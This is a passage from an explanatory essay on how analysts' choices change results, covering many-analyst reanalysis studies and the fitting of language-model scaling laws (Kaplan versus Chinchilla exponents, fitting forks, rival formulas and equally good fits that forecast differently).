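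The last two rows of the table show that unexplored models may lead only to conclusions a study has already found. Every specification in the football study was new, but each led to either a significant positive effect or no significant effect. At least nine teams reached each conclusion. A thirtieth team would almost certainly use a new specification and would probably reach one of the same two conclusions.

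But zero is only an estimate. If 10% of analysts would find a significant negative effect, a sample of 29 teams would include none of them about 5% of the time. The estimate is also low partly because the categories are so broad. There are only two or three possible answers, so a modest number of teams will soon repeat them all.

One team's conclusion may be unreliable even when all the possible conclusions are well known. In the immigration study, which had three possible conclusions, two teams' conclusions picked at random would differ 55% of the time. In the football study the figure is 44%, partly because of the cut-off for significance. Two teams both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but their confidence intervals were 1.04 to 1.57 and 0.77 to 2.13, so only the first reported an effect.

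The organisers of many-analyst studies may also pick questions that are unusually hard to settle. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and several hundred colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, for 504 reanalyses in total. Only 34% of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

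These analysts could read the original paper, which may have influenced their choices. Agreement also varied widely between studies, and all the reanalysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100. Still, agreement was much higher for conclusions (74%) than for effect sizes (34%), which suggests that counting different results overstates how often an unseen analysis would change a reader's mind.

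In brain imaging, agreement between analysts also varies with the question. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed recordings made by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about groups of people, but they agreed much less on the other two.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

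Katrin Auspurg, who later criticised the billions of welfare-state regressions, made a similar objection to the football study in 2021 with Josef Brüderl. They argued that the results varied so much because the question was vague. They found at least four interpretations among the teams:

- Do players with dark skin get more red cards on average?
- Do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone, when everything else relevant is equal?
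- Which variables best predict red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
- What unexpected patterns can unusual methods find in the data?

The first question requires controlling only for the number of games, while the second requires adjusting for things like a player's position, since defenders may get more red cards. The two answers can differ and both be correct. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) repeat the criticism in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, noting that some teams seem to have studied a simple association and others racial bias.

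Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about unequal treatment and ran 486 specifications they considered reasonable for it. All the odds ratios were above 1, and their median was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. But their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams.

That comparison exaggerates how much a clear question helps. Without the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, the standard deviation of the teams' odds ratios falls from 0.45 to about 0.18, so two teams account for most of the difference. Auspurg and Brüderl also used only logistic regression in their main analysis, whereas the teams used many types of model. A fairer comparison uses the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had studied unequal treatment, whose odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. That is still much lower than 0.18, so I think unclear questions caused a substantial part of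 the spread, but not nearly all of it.

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested the objection more directly. They asked 146 teams to estimate how a US immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, affected eligible people's chances of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, first choosing its own method, then being told which groups to compare, and finally being given a cleaned data set as well.

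| | Open method | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the estimates (percentage points) | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Lowest and highest estimates | −4.9 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
| Middle half of the sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |
| Share of estimates that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

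Specifying the design did not bring the estimates closer together, which suggests that a vague question was not the main problem. The range of the middle half of the estimates widened from 3.7 to 4.3 points, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. It narrowed to 2.7 only when the organisers supplied cleaned data. Huntington-Klein and colleagues regard this as a meaningful improvement, but the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant. Data cleaning therefore seems to be an important source of variation, and papers rarely describe it in full.

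As with a multiverse, whether to include different estimands depends on the purpose. Rohrer and colleagues count them as a finding when the aim is to document how researchers approach their data. But the ten football teams are a better sample than all 29 for judging how uncertain the answer to one question is.

### Which measures are usable?

The unseen share is useful if we calculate it for something that matters to the reader, such as the type of model or the conclusion. For full specifications it is nearly always close to 100%, so we learn very little about the study from it.

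With numerical estimates, we can calculate the chance that the next analyst's result will fall outside the current range. If N + 1 analysts work independently and their order is random, the last estimate is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The chance that it is a new lowest or highest is therefore 2/(N + 1). This is about 7% for the 29 football teams. With five reanalyses it is a third, which supports Aczel and colleagues' warning that five analysts may not capture the full variability.

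This calculation doesn't show how far outside the range the new result would be, and one unusual analysis can greatly change the range. In the study of economists, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates grew from 71 points in the open task to 146 in the task with cleaned data, even though the middle half of the estimates narrowed. It is better to report the middle half as well as the full range.

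Most researchers can't recruit dozens of teams, but they can measure how the range of results grows as they add forks to their own multiverse. The range can appear to settle and then jump when another fork is added. Suppose the toy analyst starts with the exponential fitted to all six values, which forecasts 824. Allowing the choice of data widens the range of forecasts to 104, adding the choice of fitting method widens it only to 107, and adding the choice of curve widens it to 657.

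A range that has stopped growing therefore shows only that the latest forks had little effect. To avoid depending on the order in which forks are added, the analyst can start from the full multiverse and fix one fork at a time. The range is 656 with the data fixed at all six values, and 657 with the fitting method fixed at the best line. Fixing the curve reduces it to at most 107, so the analyst should look for other kinds of curve to add.

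None of these measures can detect an option that nobody in the sample would choose or that the data do not allow. The football data recorded how many games each player had played under each referee, but not how many minutes, so none of the 29 teams could adjust for time on the pitch, and neither could any additional team using the same data.

The same applies to functional forms. Suppose 100 forecasters receive the toy data, and 30 fit a straight line while 70 fit an exponential. No type of curve appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is zero. But if none of them has heard of an S-curve, recruiting more people with the same training won't reveal it. The S-curve remains part of the catch-all hypothesis, whose probability we can't get from counting the forecasters' choices.

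## How do modelling choices change a scaling law?

Developers can't afford to train a large language model several times to find the best size, so they train many smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The fitted formula, called a *scaling law*, predicts an AI model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. This loss is separate from the fitting loss of the formula.

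The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the AI model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. An analyst has to estimate E, A, B, a and b from a set of training runs.

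*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test case with E = 1.69, A = B = 400 and a = b = 0.31. A model with a billion parameters trained on a billion tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 2.99. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute could train a model ten times larger on the same data, which lowers the loss to 2.66, or a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times the data, which lowers it to 2.60.

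To find the best split for any budget, replace D with C/(6N):

L(N) = E + A·N^(−a) + B·(6N/C)^b.

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises, because a larger model leaves less of the budget for data. At the lowest point the slope is zero, which gives

a·A·N^(−a) = b·B·(6N/C)^b,

and solving for N gives the best model size:

N* = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) · (C/6)^(b/(a+b)).

The best model size therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and the best amount of data as C^(a/(a+b)). We call b/(a+b) the *size exponent*. If a and b are equal, it is 0.5, and a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

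### Kaplan against Chinchilla

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and reported a size exponent of 0.73. Correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, had lowered the exponent from 0.88. Under this law, a developer with 100 times the budget should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times the data. The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

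In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 44 million and 16 billion parameters and found a size exponent of about 0.5. They recommended training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter at any compute budget. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained with about as much compute.

The two laws diverge widely when extrapolated. Under Kaplan's uncorrected law, the optimal model at Chinchilla's training budget would have about 3.8 trillion parameters and be trained on only 26 billion tokens. Chinchilla was more than 50 times smaller and was trained on about 50 times as much data.

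### Why did the exponents differ?

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their scaling law differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. Developers usually lower, or decay, this rate gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all their runs, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had fallen much. Hoffmann's team showed that a schedule that doesn't match the run's length raises the loss, but not that it changes the size exponent.

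In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this and other possible causes in more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the setup step by step on two web text datasets.

| Setup (each row keeps the earlier corrections unless stated) | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
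|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into predictions of the next token. Kaplan's team left this layer out of their counts of parameters and compute. This understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%, so model size appears to grow faster with the compute budget than it does.

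Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The smallest models needed extra data to get through it, which made the best model size at small compute budgets look smaller than it was. As a result, the best size seemed to grow quickly as budgets increased.

Learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only about 0.03, although Hoffmann's team had proposed it as the cause of the discrepancy with Kaplan's scaling law. The final setup has no decay and still gives an exponent of about 0.5, so the Chinchilla result does not depend on decay.

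In every setup in the table, the power law explained at least 99.3% of the variation in the best model sizes, so comparing fits could not have shown that the law in the first row was misleading. Porian and colleagues found the causes by changing how they trained the models. But the size of each step may depend on the order of the corrections, and the last step changes several settings at once, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much each cause contributed.

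Pearce and Song (2024) gave a shorter explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* and tested it by simulation. They assumed Chinchilla's formula was true and used it to generate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, leaving out the embeddings (the parameters that represent the vocabulary), the fitted size exponent was close to 0.73.

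A made-up example shows how the choice of which parameters to count can change the size exponent. Suppose the best model for a small budget has 10 million parameters, 8 million of them for the vocabulary. The best model for a budget 100 times larger has 100 million parameters, 25 million of them for the vocabulary, and trains on ten times the data. The model grows tenfold, so the size exponent is 0.5. Without the vocabulary parameters, it grows from 2 million to 75 million, or 37.5-fold. An analyst who also leaves them out of C = 6ND will calculate a 375-fold increase in compute. The size exponent is then log(37.5)/log(375), or about 0.61.

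Both explanations include parameter counting, but Porian and colleagues also needed warmup and tuning. One likely reason is that they started from Kaplan's uncorrected 0.88, while Pearce and Song were trying to explain 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. The simulation shows that counting and small models are enough to produce roughly Kaplan's exponent. It can't rule out an effect of the training settings, because simulated models have no warmup or batch size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) adds some support for the counting explanation by reproducing the discrepancy in small two-layer networks when the embeddings are counted or left out.

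### Problems with Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways, one of which was to fit all five numbers in the formula at once. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and repeated this fit. They found that the published values did not fit the reconstructed data and were inconsistent with the results of Hoffmann's other two methods.

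The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would need more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that these problems arose because the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting values, had stopped too early, and because Hoffmann's team had rounded the results in the main text. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to very large numbers. For a model with 70 billion parameters, changing a by 0.005 changes A/N^a by about 13%. When Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit, it agreed with the other two methods, which supported Chinchilla's main conclusion.

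That conclusion also holds despite some doubt about the data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that Hoffmann's paper can be read as giving three parameter counts for each model. The counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the fitted law and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter barely changed whichever count they used.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changed A and left the exponent a alone. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a much larger effect, moving a anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481. If b is 0.28, the value Hoffmann's team published, the size exponent would range from 0.58 down to 0.37. The largest change was extreme, since it removed about 40 million parameters from every model and the smallest model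 had only 42 million. But leaving out the vocabulary parameters has a similar effect, because they make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

Another of Hoffmann's methods uses parabolas, and teams at Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have since adopted it. For each compute budget, the analyst trains models of several sizes, fits a parabola to their losses against the logarithm of size, and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. The size exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these best sizes against the logarithms of the budgets.

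Czech and colleagues point out that the true curve is only approximately a parabola. If a is larger than b, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for those that are too large, which pulls the parabola's lowest point towards larger models. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from Chinchilla's published exponents, with model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best size. The method underestimated the best amount of data by about 5% at every budget. Because the percentage error was constant, the exponent was still correct.

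Errors on real data can be much larger. On the data Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the parabola method recommended about 60% more training data than a direct fit of the formula. Czech and colleagues estimate that following this recommendation would waste 6.5% of the largest Llama 3 model's budget, or about $1.4 million. Most of the error came from budgets where the tested sizes were not centred on the best one or where the curve was nearly flat. Without those budgets, the two methods almost agreed. The estimate of waste treats the direct fit as correct, so it depends on the formula being right.

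### Forks in the fitting

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws to see how many reported choices like these. Forty described how the researchers trained their models, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. In 15, readers can't find out how the researchers counted parameters or compute, and differences in that counting explain much of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla.

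Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three data sets: 245 of Chinchilla's runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and models of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Fork | Some of the options they tried | Effect on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Standard formula; the same with a = b | With a = b, close to Chinchilla's law on all three data sets; without it, on only one |
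| Runs included | Only small models; only low or only high ratios of tokens to parameters | Large changes in the recommended ratio |
| Parameter counting | With or without embeddings | Large change in one data set when N excludes them; little change when only the compute does |
| Error measure | Squared, absolute or Huber error | Less variation, but still a wide range of recommended data |
| Optimiser | Several search programs, or a plain grid search | Mostly similar, with exceptions that follow no clear pattern |
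| Starting values | 4,500 starting points, 100 random ones, or Chinchilla's published values | Little change in one data set, large changes in another |

(Huber error squares small errors but gives large ones less weight than squaring would, so that a few bad runs don't dominate the fit.)

The choice of runs had a particularly clear effect. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Testing a narrow range of ratios can therefore lead researchers to an answer close to the one they assumed.

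Starting values can have the same effect. On Chinchilla's data, a search that started from the published values ended almost exactly where it began, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a lower fitting loss. An analyst who expects Chinchilla's law and starts from its published values may well conclude that the data confirm it. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that very different values can fit almost equally well, which is part of the difficulty.

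Li and colleagues mostly changed one modelling choice at a time. Combining all the options in their eight groups of tests would give about 225,000 specifications, though some would make no sense. Most of the effects of changing several choices together remain unknown.

### The effect of which runs go into the fit

Many teams train all their models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why this is a poor way to estimate the full formula. If D is always 20N, it becomes

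L = E + A/N^a + B/(20N)^b.

When a and b are nearly equal, the last two terms shrink together as the model grows. An analyst can then use the runs to measure how quickly the loss falls along this one path, but can hardly tell how much of the fall comes from size and how much from data. The analyst needs to know that split to find the best model size for a budget.

Kricheli and colleagues compared two designs using about 1,900 small language models. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5, and the other was a full grid that combined every model size with every amount of data. Fits to the full grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. On text from Wikipedia, the fixed ratios gave a size exponent of 0.36 and the full grid gave 0.68. With 100 times the budget, the best model would be about 5 times larger according to the fixed-ratio fit and 23 times larger according to the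 grid fit.

The 0.68 may be wrong too, because that fit put E at zero, the lowest value the program allowed. Real text is never perfectly predictable, so E should be above zero. The grid's advantage may also be limited to designs like these. In 984 fully trained runs that other researchers had published, grid-like sets did better in only 47% of comparisons with fixed-ratio sets of the same size.

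A scaling law's exponent can depend on the range of the runs fitted, even when a single curve seems to fit all of them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) took power laws fitted to the course of training, split each fitting range in two and refitted. The exponent was smaller in the later half every time, even though the fit to the full range had a high R², the share of variation that a fit explains. Each half covered only about a doubling of the training data, so the individual exponents are rough, but they all changed in the same direction.

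Researchers can get more data from each run by using *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training. Choshen and colleagues tested this and other choices in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) by estimating hundreds of scaling laws, each time predicting the loss of the largest model in a family from the other models. According to the summary of their findings in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), intermediate checkpoints made the predictions substantially more accurate. Several small models could also be more useful than one large one, because repeated training runs of the same model differ by chance. Switching from squared to Huber error did not change the main trends.

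Other results make checkpoints look less dependable. Li and colleagues found that adding them only sometimes stabilised the fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) released more than 4,000 checkpoints from models of many shapes, with up to 2 billion parameters, and found that a scaling law's recommendations can depend heavily on which checkpoints the analyst uses. These findings are compatible with those of Choshen and colleagues, who scored predictions of the loss rather than recommendations about size and data, because two laws can predict nearly the same losses and still lead to different recommendations.

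### From loss to performance on tasks

Users care more about what an AI model can do than about its loss, so some researchers extend scaling laws to *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or solving problems. They usually predict a model's score on a task from its loss and assume the relationship becomes a straight line after a simple transformation.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely fit a straight line. On other tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. All 46 results come from one set of experiments, so 39% is not a general success rate.

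Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and found that the trends for three of them differed clearly between the two. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure the loss can also reverse a conclusion. On a test of conversational questions, one training dataset looked better than another when the loss was measured on web text, but worse when measured on computer code.

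### Which rival formulas have researchers tested?

Some tests use a rival that is easy to beat. Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law with an exponential that levels off, varying either size or data while holding the other fixed. They trained their models on ordinary text and on random walks on networks of points. When they varied the data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. This is good evidence against an exponential, but the exponential is only one alternative, like the straight line in the toy study. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, can reduce an estimated exponent to less than half its proper value.

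They also criticise the standard two-variable formula, which they say lacks theoretical support. A small neural network predicted the losses of held-out runs more accurately than the formula did. The network could therefore be used to find the best model size within the range of the data, but there is little reason to trust such a flexible model far outside that range.

Kaplan's team had used a different formula from the start:

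L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q,

where N₀, D₀, p and q are the numbers to estimate. The standard formula adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. In Kaplan's formula, it depends on the size of the model.

Few researchers have tested Kaplan's formula directly. Li and colleagues tried many ways of fitting it, but their fits kept putting the optimal amount of training data at a single token. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan's paper left out details of the procedure. Kricheli and colleagues were able to fit the formula to their small models. In the worst case, its R² on held-out runs was 0.51 with fixed ratios and 0.91 with the full grid. But their experiment was meant to compare these two designs, not to decide between formulas.

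Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the idea behind Kaplan's formula by adding one exponent, k, to the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

If k is 1, this is the standard formula. With any other value, the effect of data depends on model size. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas with the same optimiser and error measure, so neither had an advantage in tuning. They used 404 published runs, called Farseer, and 134 of their own. The table gives the average error in predicting the loss of held-out runs.

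| Held-back runs | Farseer, standard formula | Farseer, with k | Own runs, standard formula | Own runs, with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fitted runs | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Far larger models with far more data | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

These small errors in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the test case at the start of the section, lowering the loss of 2.60 by 1% takes about 20% more compute.

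The formula with k does better in every row, but in the last row, which is closest to what a developer needs from a forecast, the formulas barely differ on the published runs. The clear advantage for k comes from only three very large runs by Videau and colleagues themselves. The choice of formula still matters a great deal for planning. On held-back Farseer runs within the fitted range, the R² was 0.995 for the standard formula and 0.998 with k, yet the two recommend token-to-parameter ratios that differ by a factor of 100 at the largest training budgets.

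*Broken power laws* make a bigger change to the formula. An ordinary power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a broken one is several straight segments joined by smooth bends. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to size, data and other variables at once. They tested six formulas, including the standard one, on 23 image-recognition tasks and nine language tasks, judging each by its predictions beyond the fitted range. Their full formula was the best on 22 of the 32 tasks, and simplified versions of it were the best on the other ten.

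The language tasks included Chinchilla's own runs, which Hoffmann's team shared. The standard formula's typical error on the held-out losses was about 1.7%, compared with 0.4% for the broken power law. Broken power laws have many more adjustable parameters, but overfitting alone would not explain why they predict held-out runs better.

A formula that allows for bends can still fail to predict one. Caballero and colleagues tested theirs on a puzzle where small networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improve. They also simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. Even then, the formula predicted the curve beyond a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

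## How far apart can equally good scaling-law fits forecast?

Even if AI developers settled all these disputes and fitted the same formula to the same training runs, their forecasts could differ widely, because very different constants in the formula can fit the runs almost equally well.

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. An analyst who wants the best five-variable regression from a set of 30 variables has about 140,000 to choose from. Many will usually fit within 1% of the best one, and each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting values, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data.

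The *Rashomon set* contains every model that fits nearly as well as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as

R(ε) = {f in F such that Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε}.

F is the class of models the analyst allows, and f* is a reference model, usually the best in the class. The tolerance, ε, can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the best loss. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows F to mix types of formula, such as straight lines and polynomials. Here F has a single scaling-law formula, and each f is that formula with one set of values for its constants.

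### Different floors, same data

The simplest scaling law with a floor is L = E + A/x^a, where L is the loss, E is the floor, and x is the training compute. Suppose there are five training runs, each using four times the compute of the one before, and each measured loss varies randomly by around 1%. For any fixed exponent a, an ordinary regression gives the best-fitting E and A. The table shows the results for three exponents. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run, and the fitting loss is the sum of squared errors.

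| Compute | Measured loss | Fit with a = 0.10 | Fit with a = 0.15 | Fit with a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| 16 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| 64 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.59 |
| 256 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| A | | 1.728 | 1.301 | 1.093 |
| Floor E | | 1.461 | 1.900 | 2.119 |
| Fitting loss | | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |
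| Predicted loss at 65,536 | not measured | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 2.2 | not measured | 4,900 | 18,000 | 440,000 |

The fits with exponents of 0.10 and 0.20 are equally good, and both are within 0.04 of every measurement. The fit with the 0.10 exponent has a lower loss floor but approaches it more slowly, so the two fits predict nearly the same losses over the range of the runs. At 256 times the compute of the largest run, their predicted losses differ by 0.21, or about 10%. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.2 differ about 90-fold.

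The gap in compute is so much larger because the curve flattens. Its slope against the logarithm of compute is −a(L − E), which shrinks to zero as the loss nears the floor. In the fit with a = 0.20, lowering the loss by 0.02 takes about 10% more compute starting from the smallest run. Starting from a loss of 2.2, the same improvement takes about four times as much. The 90-fold difference applies only to one target loss. For a target of 2.0, the low-floor fit predicts about 115,000 units of compute, while the high-floor fit predicts that the loss never gets that low.

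The floor is hard to estimate from affordable runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the most difficult number in its formula to identify, because the informative runs combine very large models with very large amounts of data. When Videau and colleagues added an exponent to the standard formula, their estimate of the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on one set of runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on another. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the team could not measure the floor directly.

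Even if the analyst knows the loss floor, an error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the fit is extrapolated. An exponent that is off by 0.01 changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 2% at ten times the largest run and 6% at 300 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with simulated runs and a fixed floor, and notes that having to estimate the floor adds uncertainty.

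When a scaling law has separate terms for model size and data, equally good fits can also divide the loss differently between the two. In the earlier test case, E = 1.69, A = B = 400 and both exponents are 0.31. Changing A to 500 and B to 147 gives practically the same loss for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For a billion-parameter model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, however, the original version predicts a loss of 2.49 and the changed one predicts 2.56. Kricheli and colleagues checked whether 24 published sets of runs covered a wide enough range of token-to-parameter ratios to separate A from B reliably, and 13 did not. Most of the 13 missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so their estimates of the split are weak but still somewhat informative.

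### The ambiguity in real training runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the problem on four real data sets: 149 runs from Apple, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 report, 123 from Chinchilla and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin project. They fitted the standard formula in the usual way, by running an optimizer from a grid of starting values and keeping the best result. With five parameters and five starting values for each, the optimizer runs 5⁵ = 3,125 times.

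The resulting fits had a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. A finer grid usually led to a better fit, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. The usual method returns the best fit it has found without showing how much better another fit could be.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other fits that were at least as good as the one from the standard grid. For each data set, they found the fits with the highest and lowest predicted losses at 300 times the largest training budget, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 14-fold on one data set, 146-fold on another, and by amounts in between on the other two. The search could have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

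However, they don't show how much ambiguity would remain if everyone found the best fit. When the standard fit's error is well above the minimum, many of the fits that are at least as good would fail a stricter test, so a better search would remove part of the range. But the gap was tiny in absolute terms. All the standard fits were within 0.00001 of the minimum, which for this error measure means they missed the runs by at most about one percentage point more, on average, than the best fit did.

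A team's forecast can still be accurate when the range of possible forecasts is wide. The Marin team published a forecast for its largest Delphi model before training it, using 300 times less compute than the training run. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. Delphi is one of the four data sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold range. The success is good evidence for Marin's whole procedure, including its careful training recipe. But it is a single forecast, and it doesn't show that the small runs alone ruled out the other fits.

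### Searching every possible fit

An analyst needs to know the lowest possible fitting loss to judge how good a fit is. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculate it to within a chosen margin using branch and bound, a standard method that divides the possible parameter values into regions and proves that most of the regions can't contain the best fit.

The proof depends on rewriting the formula. In L = E + A/x^a, raising the exponent lowers the prediction when x is above 1 and raises it when x is below 1, so the effect depends on the units. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore measure compute relative to the smallest run and write

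L = E + C·r^s, where s = ln(x/x_min), C = A/(x_min)^a and r = e^(−a).

C is now the predicted loss above the floor at the smallest run, and r is close to 1 when the exponent is small. Because s is never negative for the observed runs, increasing E, C or r never lowers a prediction. If an analyst allows a range of values for each of these numbers, the three ranges together form a *box*. The lowest prediction in the box comes from setting all three numbers to their lowest values, and the highest comes from setting all three to their highest.

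One box of fits to the five toy runs has E between 1.0 and 1.2, C between 1.5 and 1.7, and the exponent between 0.10 and 0.15. Every fit in this box predicts a loss between 2.5 and 2.9 for the smallest run. The measured loss is 3.21, so each fit misses by at least 0.31. That error alone adds at least 0.096 to the fitting loss, more than 70 times the total for the best fit in the table. The analyst can therefore discard all of the infinitely many fits in the box without checking any of them individually.

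The full search works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all the allowed values.
2. For each run, measure how far the observed loss is from the range of predictions in the box. If it is inside the range, count the distance as zero. Combine these distances into a lower bound on the fitting loss of every fit in the box.
3. Cut the box with the smallest lower bound in half along its widest side, calculate new bounds for the halves, and test a fit from each one.
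4. Discard any box whose lower bound is no better than the best fit found so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the best fit is within the chosen margin of the smallest remaining lower bound.

The lower bound in step 2 can be below the loss of the best fit in a box, because the parameter values that suit one run may not suit another. For example, a box with E between 1.8 and 2.0, C between 1.2 and 1.4, and an exponent between 0.14 and 0.16 gives a range of predictions that includes each of the five toy measurements. Its lower bound is therefore zero, although no single fit in the box matches all five exactly. As the boxes get smaller, the predictions within each box become more alike, and the bound approaches the true fitting loss.

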